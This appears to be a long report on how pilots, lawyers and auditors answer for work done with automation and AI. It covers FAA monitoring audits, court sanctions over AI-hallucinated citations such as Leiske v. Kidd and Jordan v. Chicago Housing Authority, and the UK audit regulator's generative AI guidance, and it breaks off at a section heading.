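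A recorder can't show what a pilot was thinking, so aviation relies on confidential reports for that. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and that the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together.

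If a pilot misreads an autopilot setting but corrects the mistake just in time, there is no crash to investigate, so investigators would never learn of it without a report. But voluntary reports can't show how common such mistakes are, and pilots can't report errors they never noticed. Flight data partly fill these gaps.

When an accident happens, the NTSB investigates to find the probable cause and recommend changes. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the crew. US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but does not have to follow them.

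In 1994, the NTSB found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 major airline accidents (84%). It had selected accidents in which the crew played a part, so the share across all accidents would be lower. The figure is still high enough to suggest that airlines should train and test monitoring as a separate skill.

### Where the system fell short

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft had been too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This left the automatic throttle in a mode that no longer controlled speed, but the crew seem to have expected it to. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed, and the pilots tried to abandon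 the landing only when they were less than 100 feet up.

The NTSB concluded that the crew had not properly understood the automation and had failed to monitor the airspeed. It also criticised the complexity of the system and how Boeing and Asiana had explained it. The pilot flying was an experienced captain with fewer than 50 hours on the 777. The instructor beside him was on his first trip in that role, and a third pilot sat behind them. The instructor was qualified to supervise the flight and had the authority to intervene, but he did so too late. Asiana is a South Korean airline and its pilots did not train under the FAA's airline rules, so the crash is poor evidence about American licensing in particular, although South Korea also licenses and retests its pilots.

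Two months later, a working group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers published a review of cockpit automation. The FAA had raised similar concerns in 1996 about how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. Equipment and training had improved greatly since, but the working group still found problems with manual flying, awareness of speed and altitude, and pilots' reliance on automation. It recommended standards for maintaining manual skills, with opportunities to practise them.

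Manual flying skills include thinking as well as handling the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

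An earlier Flight Safety Foundation study, summarised in the inspector general's audit, tested 30 experienced airline pilots using only basic instruments. They averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, although 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They scored best on takeoffs and worst on holding patterns, in which a pilot flies loops while keeping track of position, wind and time. That would fit with Casner's finding that mental skills fade first. Both studies can show weak skills, but neither can prove skill loss, the decline of a person's unaided ability after long reliance on automation, because neither tested the same pilots before they had spent years with automation.

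The inspector general's auditors examined whether the FAA was dealing with the problem. They chose nine of 81 airlines at random and obtained 19 simulator training plans, of which only five specifically mentioned monitoring by pilots. Eight of the nine airlines covered monitoring in courses on teamwork and leadership, but the auditors did not think this was enough. None of the simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. Two of the airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

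The formal tests had a similar weakness. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot could therefore do well on a test without showing the skills needed when the autopilot fails. The audit also cites a 2013 NASA study that found that responses practised in predictable training exercises may not carry over to surprises in real flight.

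The FAA and its auditors at the DOT Office of Inspector General disagreed most about whether anyone can measure how well pilots monitor automation. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the crew's spoken call-outs. Industry experts suggested testing whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path. The auditors wanted the FAA to develop such measures, partly because pilots concentrate on the skills that examiners test. The FAA refused to base training on metrics and offered to define monitoring duties instead. The auditors seem to have had the better argument, since defining duties doesn't measure how well a pilot performs them after hours of uneventful flight.

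On manual flying, the FAA pointed to the new simulator exercises that US airline pilots now repeat. It adopted them in 2013 but did not require airlines to introduce them until 2019. The auditors replied that the FAA had not shown how it knew the exercises would be enough.

The problem extends beyond the United States. At the 2019 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, a working paper called for recommendations on maintaining manual skills and for states to take steps against "automation dependency" (ICAO, 2019). Six years later, a panel on training and licensing was still reviewing the matter (Straume, 2025, *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*). An ICAO working group has since found that many pilots rely too much on automated systems and have weak basic hand-flying skills,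 according to Massy-Beresford and Broderick in Aviation Week (*ICAO Study*). The group blames training and guidance that have not kept up with the technology.

The FAA's most detailed response is its 2022 guidance on flightpath management, which tells airlines to make every pilot responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and for being "fully capable" of flying it by hand. It also recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. The FAA warns against policies that deal only with how to use automation, because they can shift responsibility from the pilots to the system. This is good advice, but it has no force of law, and airlines can satisfy the underlying regulations in other ways. The simulator exercises and the duty to monitor are binding, but whether pilots regularly fly by hand on real flights depends largely on the airline.

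### How much credit does licensing deserve?

Airline flying is extremely safe. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 1.13 accidents per million flights worldwide in 2024, and seven of that year's accidents were fatal. These figures alone don't show that licences and retesting produced this record.

The timing makes it hard to credit the 1,500-hour rule in particular for the safety record of US airlines. Between the Colgan crash in February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, but the rule took effect more than four years into that period. European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours and also have an excellent record. The American run ended when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Preventing such a collision depends heavily on air traffic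 control and route design.

Engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings have also improved over the decades. Automation has improved too, and the DOT Office of Inspector General credits it with contributing to the safety record while warning about fading skills. Pilots may become worse at flying by hand while passengers become safer, just as a less attentive reviewer with a better AI system may let fewer errors through. No country has run one set of airlines with proficiency checks and another without, so nobody knows how many accidents the checks prevent. The checks probably matter most in the rare emergencies that automation can't handle.

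### What pilots want from AI in the cockpit

In 2025, two pilots' organisations set out conditions for bringing AI into this system. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents them worldwide. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, argues that an AI system should only offer a pilot options, with an explanation of how it selected them and how confident it is. They say the pilot should choose among the options or reject them all, start any action, and be able to override automation that relies on AI.

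ECA and IFALPA base their case partly on liability. If a pilot and an AI system shared a decision, it might be unclear who was responsible, and pilots might act to protect themselves from blame instead of choosing the safest course. The two groups therefore want people's control to match their accountability. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what an AI system showed a pilot at any moment, which would extend the principle of the flight recorder to AI advice.

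They oppose using "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can trace, in any safety role, and want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as other aircraft equipment. Taken literally, this would seem to exclude most large neural networks for now. They ask for "calibrated trust", with pilots relying on a system only as far as its abilities justify, and reject efforts to promote trust for its own sake.

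Pilots' organisations have an interest in keeping pilots in charge. They also want a share of the value when companies build AI products from pilots' flight data, and a ban on using that data without pilots' collective consent. Some of this is ordinary bargaining, but airlines collect the data on the understanding that they will use it for safety. Pilots who fear other uses may become less willing to cooperate with the programmes that reveal their mistakes.

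The demand for options is less convincing than the demand for good records. An AI system can steer people without making the decision, as the recruitment experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed. Having a choice also doesn't always help. When two airliners are on course to collide, the existing warning system gives each crew a single instruction, such as to climb, and pilots train to follow it at once, even if it contradicts an air traffic controller. Reading a list of options with confidence levels would take seconds the crew may not have.

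## What must lawyers and their firms do when they use AI?

Lawyers may use AI to research and draft, but a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it. Colleagues can help check the citations, but the duty is non-delegable, meaning the lawyer still owes it after giving the task to someone or something else. Law firms must set rules for using AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff follow them.

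Lawyers need a licence, but unlike airline pilots, they don't have to pass a practical test every few months to keep it. Instead, courts punish errors after they happen, often because an opponent found them. Opponents have good reason to look for mistakes and judges publish many of their rulings, so law probably has the fullest public record of AI errors of any profession.

### What a signature certifies

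Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Many states have similar rules. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, New York federal judge Failla cites a 2024 appeals court ruling to explain that lawyers must, at a minimum, read the authorities they rely on. A lawyer who reads a case and misjudges it in good faith has at least made an inquiry, unlike one who never read it.

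People who represent themselves make the same certification. In April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois fined one such plaintiff $5,000 for a motion with 13 invented cases, quotations and statements of law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026). The judge had chosen not to fine her for an earlier brief that contained at least 17 such errors.

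The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger was suing an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers researched the law with ChatGPT, and another signed the resulting court filing without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find several of the cases, but the passenger's lawyers stood by the citations and gave the court what they presented as the text of the missing rulings. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found bad faith, based partly on "conscious avoidance", according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Conscious avoidance means seeing a high probability that something is wrong and choosing not to find out. After *Mata*, it became much harder for lawyers to claim they didn't know that AI can invent cases.

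Rule 11 covers only court papers. Other duties come from state rules of professional conduct, which are generally based on models written by the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation.

| Model rule | Duty | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Competence | Know the tool's limits and check its output |
| 3.3 | Candour | Never knowingly mislead a court, and correct false statements |
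| 5.1 | Supervision of lawyers | Set policies and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers comply |
| 5.3 | Supervision of others | Do the same for paralegals and outside services |

In 2024, the ABA applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512. Before giving AI output to a court, lawyers must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and the omission of an important case. An omission is harder to catch than an invented case because there is no citation to look up. The opinion also tells managers to set clear policies, but the amount of checking can depend on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because the ABA does not license or discipline lawyers, though judges cite it.

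Lawyers must still check AI output when they use a specialist legal tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering. Those tests are about two years old, and current products may do better. But in April 2026, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal companies, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from the owner of the legal database Westlaw.

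### *Leiske v. Kidd*, step by step

In January 2026, a senior partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger was preparing a brief in a dispute over whether his clients' opponents had to advance their legal costs. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was trying out a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). He left the cite-check, a comparison of each citation and quotation with its source, to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He filed the brief on 22 January without verifying the authorities himself.

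Five days later, the other side pointed out false citations, invented quotations and statements of law that the cited cases did not support. The partner admitted the next day that he had used AI, attributed the failure to an oversight in the paralegal's check, and filed a corrected brief.

The correction in *Leiske v. Kidd* made things worse. It removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false claims in place. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real case about using company money for personal benefit, for the idea that people who run companies almost always share those companies' financial interests. When the opponents objected, the partner accused them of seeking an advantage and said they should have discussed the errors with him first. Judge Will (2026) replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

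*Perconti* would pass a check that confirmed only that each case exists. To catch an error like this, someone has to read the ruling and think about it. Such an error is closer to the kind that people mostly missed in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

Will decided the costs dispute in the clients' favour on 2 February but left the citation problem open. In July, she ordered the partner to explain who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and why the quotation marks had been removed but the claims kept. The firm also had to produce its AI policies and show how it had communicated them.

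On 13 November, the court fined the partner $2,500 and required him to pay it personally. It held that lawyers may normally rely on paralegals and junior colleagues to check citations, but a signatory who knowingly puts AI text into a draft must make sure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that they support the argument. The court weighed his early attempts to deflect blame against his later acceptance of responsibility and his long record. It saw no point in ordering more training, because he had already completed several courses on AI ethics and taught colleagues himself.

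Delaware's Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its partners' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. The firm avoided joint responsibility because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation. It had banned unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and set up a working group in 2024. In July 2025, it adopted a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output. By January 2026, more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training.

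This seems a generous reading of "exceptional", since any large firm can write a policy and run a course. The policy also failed to stop the person best placed to know it. Still, a firm that faces the same penalty whatever it does has less reason to write a policy, and no policy can stop a partner determined to bypass it. A better test might be whether the firm ever checked that people were following its rules, for instance by sampling filed briefs.

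### A firm that had a policy and still paid

In December 2025, an Illinois judge ordered the firm Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and the partner who signed its filings to pay $10,000. The firm had represented the Chicago Housing Authority against two families whose children suffered brain damage from lead paint. After a jury awarded the families $24 million, the firm asked the judge to overturn the result. Its motion relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, a state Supreme Court ruling that ChatGPT had made up and that the families' lawyer could not find. The fake ruling allowed the kind of evidence the judge had barred from the trial.

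The order by Cushing (2025), in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, shows how several layers of review can fail together. The partner who drafted the passage had written about the risks of unverified AI output, but she didn't check the case it cited and expected colleagues to review her work. The signing partner looked for typing errors and factual mistakes and relied on his team for the law. His assistant filed the motion using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

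The signing partner argued that nobody could expect him to check all 58 or so citations. Cushing gave this some weight, but answered that a reasonable inquiry would at least include reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute of the trial. That is less than the New York standard of reading everything. A busy signatory may find it useful to start with any case that seems too good to be true.

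Like the Delaware firm, Goldberg Segalla had an AI policy, which prohibited use without approval until five days before the firm filed the motion and then required careful review of any output. The firm accepted responsibility for the false citations, so Cushing didn't have to decide whether the policy excused it. Its lawyers had also made the problem much worse. At a hearing 58 days after the families' lawyer exposed *Mack*, the signing partner said three times that only one citation was false. The families' lawyer then spent 59.5 hours finding 14 misrepresented cases in the motion, plus more errors in two earlier filings. At the $1,000 an hour that Cushing accepted for this work, that time cost $59,500, which is the total the firm and the partner had to pay.

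Cushing considered the conduct after the mistake was discovered more serious than the mistake itself. He also noted that the firm had blamed AI for only two of the false citations and had not explained the other invented quotations and holdings. The client suffered too, because Cushing struck out its argument that the jury's award was excessive. The drafter had lost her job, but she paid nothing in this case because Illinois's rule covers only the person who signs.

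According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), the judge in an Alabama case criticised the firm Burrill Watkins because it paid for an AI tool and encouraged lawyers to use it, but couldn't explain how it enforced any policy on responsible use.

Promptly making amends can help a firm avoid further penalties. In another Alabama case, the large firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 towards legal fees that its hallucinated citations had caused. The judge reprimanded the lawyer but imposed no further penalty on the firm, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

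Judges also make allowances for individual signers. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but sanctioned only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who helps out-of-state colleagues file in a local court. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

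### A client who lost the case

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, Affable lost because of its lawyer's conduct. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued several sellers, including Affable, over its trademarks. Affable's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the claim in a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Another defendant's lawyer noticed and gave him a chance to withdraw the brief. He responded by asking that lawyer to check his next draft.

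Judge Failla ordered him to explain himself. His answer contained another false quotation, which he attributed to the *Mata* ruling. The words came from an article about *Mata* on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm that Cushing sanctioned a few months later. While waiting for a hearing, the lawyer submitted a third document that cited another nonexistent case.

He said he had found cases through Google and put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He also said he could no longer afford some of the main legal databases, but admitted he could have used them at a bar library. AI review might help a lawyer find problems, but the lawyer still has a duty to read the cases.

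In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a decision on its defence. She considered whether the lawyer had acted in bad faith, whom his conduct had harmed, whether it formed a pattern, whether he had corrected it and whether he was likely to repeat it. She found that all five factors supported this sanction and concluded that no lesser one would work.

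American law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do in court. In one case, a court entered a default judgment against a client after its lawyer repeatedly submitted filings with AI hallucinations. The client chose the lawyer but probably had little chance of spotting a false citation. Its remedy now is presumably a malpractice suit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). The lawyer must also pay $38,877.59 in fees to the colleague who reported him. Judge Failla reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because the lawyer worked alone and could not easily afford them, according to National Law Review (2026).

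### England's warning to the profession

The High Court in London addressed the issue in June 2025 in *Ayinde v Haringey*, which it heard together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In the bank case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

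English lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. The judges listed how courts could enforce that duty, from a public rebuke and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a referral to the police. They found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior. Instead, they referred the lawyers to their regulators.

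The judges also decided that guidance on AI was not enough by itself. They told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managers of solicitors' firms to take practical steps, and warned that courts would ask about those steps in future cases. The problem has continued. By September 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected British cases, seven of them in the latest update.

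### What the international count includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He doesn't try to count every false citation.

On 12 October 2026, the list contained 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill analysed the American entries and found that 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The yearly figures for lawyers are below.

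| Year | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

If the 2026 pace holds, the year will end with about 460 cases, a little more than twice the 2025 total. The number grew almost fifteenfold in 2025, so the percentage growth has slowed a lot, though the number of cases added each year has not fallen.

Not all 587 entries record a punishment, because courts sometimes only issue a warning or ask for an explanation. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. The largest payment, in Oregon, was about $110,000. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge calling the case "a notorious outlier".

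The count doesn't measure how often lawyers who use AI make mistakes, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are or how many errors go unnoticed. The number of listed cases is roughly the number of AI-assisted filings, multiplied by the share that contain a false authority and the share of those that a court catches and writes about. Suppose lawyers make 10,000 such filings in one year, 2% contain a false authority, and courts catch and write about a tenth of those. The list then gains 20 cases that year. If the next year brings 40,000 filings, a 1% error rate and courts that catch and write about a fifth, the list gains 80 cases, even though the error rate has halved. These numbers are invented, but AI use and detection have probably both risen.

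### Do sanctions deter lawyers?

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against repeating the mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive, when the list of cases had reached 116, 20 of them from a single month. Cushing took the growing number of sanctions orders as evidence that they "have not stemmed the tide". Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

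The rising count does not establish that sanctions fail to deter errors. Sanctions may have prevented many errors, but AI use may have grown fast enough to push the total up anyway. Most of the American cases also involve people without lawyers, who are unlikely to follow news about legal discipline. The slower growth in lawyers' cases could mean that penalties have begun to work, but it could also reflect better AI tools or slower adoption. A good test would check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a well-known sanction, then compare the error rates among lawyers who used AI.

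Fines alone probably do little to deter lawyers from skipping checks. Reading 58 cases at 15 minutes each takes 14.5 hours. At the $575 an hour that Failla accepted as reasonable, that is about $8,300 of work, nearly three times the median payment, and many lawyers who skip it will never be caught. But lawyers have also lost jobs and clients, and a suspension can stop them from working. In 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer who had discovered his fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern. He served 90 days of a suspension of a year and a day, and the rest was put on hold during probation.

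Fines also work best on people who know they are taking a risk. A lawyer who expects the AI to be right, or expects a colleague to check it, isn't weighing a penalty against the time saved. The Illinois drafter knew that ChatGPT could hallucinate but said she hadn't realised it could invent whole cases. More publicity might have helped her, but the Delaware partner already knew the dangers well enough to teach them, so he probably wouldn't have learned anything from it.

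Sanctions may encourage lawyers to be honest about mistakes more than they encourage them to avoid mistakes. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, noting that an apology and prompt disclosure might have reduced the penalty. The prospect of a lighter penalty gives lawyers a reason to admit an error once someone has challenged a citation, but less reason to report one that nobody else has noticed. Confidential reporting, like that used in aviation, might help in those cases.

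Some courts have tried adding another certification. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states considered a special certificate for AI but decided against it. A signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry, so a second certificate is mostly a reminder. It might still help someone who signs at the end of a long day, but the Illinois signature that came from a template suggests that such a step can quickly become automatic.

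### Errors that no opponent finds

Courts depend heavily on opposing lawyers to point out false citations. Failla justified the payment to the lawyer who reported the *Flycatcher* errors partly by saying that courts need this help. National Law Review suggests that such awards could give opposing lawyers a financial reason to look for false citations.

Opposing counsel can also miss false citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases that he said he had copied from someone else's brief. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the appeals court also criticised opposing counsel, though more mildly, for failing to notice. Both sides accepted the legal standard that the false cases supported, so nobody had much reason to look them up. In a Kansas case, the court did not establish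 whether a brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's automated reference checker found at least two. He has an interest in showing that the tool works, because he offers demonstrations of it to potential users, but anyone can search for a case to confirm that it is missing.

Much legal work never reaches a court or an opponent. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant whether a client can still sue a former business partner, and it invents a ruling under which the deadline has passed. The lawyer passes this on, and the client drops a good claim. The other side won't complain, no judge will read the advice, and the client may never learn that the ruling was false. The duty of competence applies to this advice as it does to a brief, but Rule 11 does not, and the error would probably never appear in Charlotin's list.

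Contracts are slightly different, because the other party's lawyer usually reads them. But that lawyer is looking for terms that hurt their own client, and may leave in a clause that hurts yours. An AI-drafted clause that fails to limit a company's liability could go unnoticed for years, until a dispute arises. By then, it may be impossible to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. ABA guidance requires lawyers to tell a current client about a serious mistake in their work, but they can't do so if they haven't noticed it.

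## How do auditors, doctors, engineers and financial firms answer for AI-assisted work?

Auditors, doctors, engineers and brokers remain responsible for work they do with AI, but their rules rarely say how much of the AI's output they must check. Unlike lawyers, whose opponents often expose false citations, these professionals have no opponent checking their work. Their errors tend to surface through an inspection, a complaint, or a disaster such as a company's collapse or a patient's injury.

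The table shows who does what. The audit column covers Britain and the United States, and the other columns describe American rules.

| | Audit | Medicine | Engineering | Brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | The partner in charge or the firm | The treating doctor | The licensed engineer, with a seal | A licensed supervisor, for reviewed business |
| Who supervises? | The partner in charge | The doctor, within a hospital or practice | The engineer who seals the work | Licensed supervisors |
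| What must they record? | Evidence, work done and conclusions | The patient's care and the reasons for it | The sealed plans; other records vary by state | Written procedures and proof of review |
| Who inspects? | An audit regulator, on a schedule | Medical boards, mostly after complaints | Building officials; licensing boards after complaints | Financial regulators, routinely |

Auditing, medicine, engineering and finance generally don't require people to pass a test in catching AI errors before they rely on AI at work. An auditor can usually start using a new AI tool after some training, whereas a pilot moving to a new type of airliner has to qualify on it.

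### Three ways AI can spoil an audit

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of errors large enough to mislead investors. In March 2026, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on generative AI and AI agents, mainly for the central teams that build audit firms' AI tools. The FRC calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). A working group that included eight audit firms helped develop the guidance, according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*.

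The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to an audit into three categories. A "deficient output" is itself flawed, because it contains inventions, omissions, distortions, poor reasoning or contradictions. "Misuse" means the output is sound but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, an auditor might mistake a tool's correct summary of the lease clauses in a set of contracts for a summary of the whole contracts, and never look for other obligations. A "non-compliant methodology" is a fault in the firm's instructions. The tool works and the staff use it as told, but the resulting evidence is too weak to meet auditing standards.

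Misuse is easy to overlook, because a reviewer who compares the lease summary with the contracts will find nothing wrong with it.

The FRC also describes four kinds of mitigation. A firm can design the tool well, test and certify it for a particular use, train staff and set rules for using it, and have people review its output or oversee it while it runs. A firm that does more of one may do less of another. The FRC accepts that an error-prone tool may be the right choice if it makes the audit as a whole more likely to find false figures. That is sensible, but a firm can only judge this if it knows roughly how often the tool is wrong.

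### A year of board minutes

Auditors often read the minutes of a company's board meetings for signs of trouble. In one of the FRC's examples, an imaginary firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes and flags what deserves attention. The directors might mention a late payment by their largest customer in March, a dispute with that customer in June and a new bank loan in September. Each item looks minor, but together they suggest that the customer may never pay and that the accounts may overstate what the company is owed.

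The tool first cuts the minutes into sections and gives each one a permanent label. It then summarises each meeting separately, searches the whole year's minutes for themes that can't be seen in any single meeting, and merges the results. Dividing the job gives the model less to handle at once. Each statement in the summary must cite a labelled section, so the auditor can look up the source.

Specialists write the model's instructions, which include mentioning a matter when its relevance is uncertain. An auditor who wants different instructions has to consult a central team. Before releasing the tool, the firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but does not require perfect results. The firm also warns staff that the summaries will sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong.

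The auditor must then read the minutes too. This requirement probably does the most to prevent a missed warning, because citations help an auditor catch invented or distorted statements but not omissions. If the tool leaves out the June dispute, the auditor can find it only by reading the June minutes.

The example also deals with the other two risks. An auditor might treat the summary as a full account of the company's year and skip other enquiries, so the training explains what the summary covers. The firm considers the risk from its methodology low, because the tool adds to an existing procedure rather than replacing one. The auditor records in the audit file that they used the tool and how its output affected their later work and conclusions.

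This is strong oversight, but it saves little reading. The imaginary firm considered a more complex system that might make reading the minutes unnecessary, but decided this was too uncertain with current models. The summary is meant to focus the auditor's reading, so the auditor will presumably see it first, which risks automation bias. Reading the minutes first would better protect the auditor's independent judgment, but the reading would be somewhat less focused.

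### Contracts that nobody opens

The FRC's other example relies much less on people. A company recognises revenue under many contracts, and the auditor can test only some of them. An AI tool searches them all for terms that make errors more likely, such as refunds or payments that depend on a later event, and gives each contract a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a set level. Nobody checks the individual scores, but the auditor considers whether the overall selection makes sense for that company.

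In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 contracts contain serious revenue errors. A random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. A tool that also selects 50 contracts but finds seven of the ten bad ones is far more useful, even though it misses three. Auditors often choose samples by risk already, which would reduce the tool's advantage, but the example shows why the FRC doesn't insist that a person check everything.

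Nobody reviews the three contracts that the tool missed. The tool refers uncertain cases to a person, but this doesn't help when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The firm therefore depends on its tests to know whether the tool finds seven bad contracts or only two. The FRC considers performance in testing a good proxy for performance in use, which seems fair only if the client's contracts resemble those in the tests.

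### Did the large firms measure the effect on quality?

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools. It found "no formal monitoring" by the firms to measure the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many audit teams used a tool, typically to manage software licences. Only two of the six explicitly recorded a tool's limitations on the forms they used to certify it.

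The finding is limited evidence about today's AI because it covers automated tools in general, including ordinary data analysis, and relies on information the firms supplied in 2024. At that time, they used generative AI only for support, such as chatbots, and not to gather audit evidence.

KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain, Emily Jefferis, said that assessing AI's effect on quality is "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). She said the firm carefully tracked adoption and was close to its aim of having every auditor use AI on every engagement. AI's effect is hard to judge from serious audit failures, which are rare and have many causes, but a firm could plant known errors in old audit files and compare how many its teams find with and without the tool. A firm that tracks only adoption can end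 up spreading a tool before it knows whether the tool helps.

By July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write audit documentation, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The regulator inspects audits every year at the 12 largest firms and at least every three or six years at the others that audit listed companies, banks and insurers. Of the 116 audits it inspected in 2025/26, 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. The FRC did not report separate results for audits that used AI, so these figures don't measure AI's effect on audit quality. When firms examined why audits had gone wrong, they often found that senior reviewers had joined too late or were too absorbed in the detail to assess the audit as a whole. AI could make this problem worse by giving those reviewers more material.

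The FRC may learn more through enforcement. In its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026*, the FRC says it expects "extensive scrutiny" of AI in the year ahead and warns that people under investigation must be ready to identify, explain and justify how they used it. It also advises firms to include AI use in their record-keeping rules. In one recent case, a firm deleted potentially large numbers of an audit team's emails after an investigation had begun. If a firm lost its AI prompts and outputs in the same way, an investigator might never find out whether anyone had questioned those outputs.

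### American and international rules

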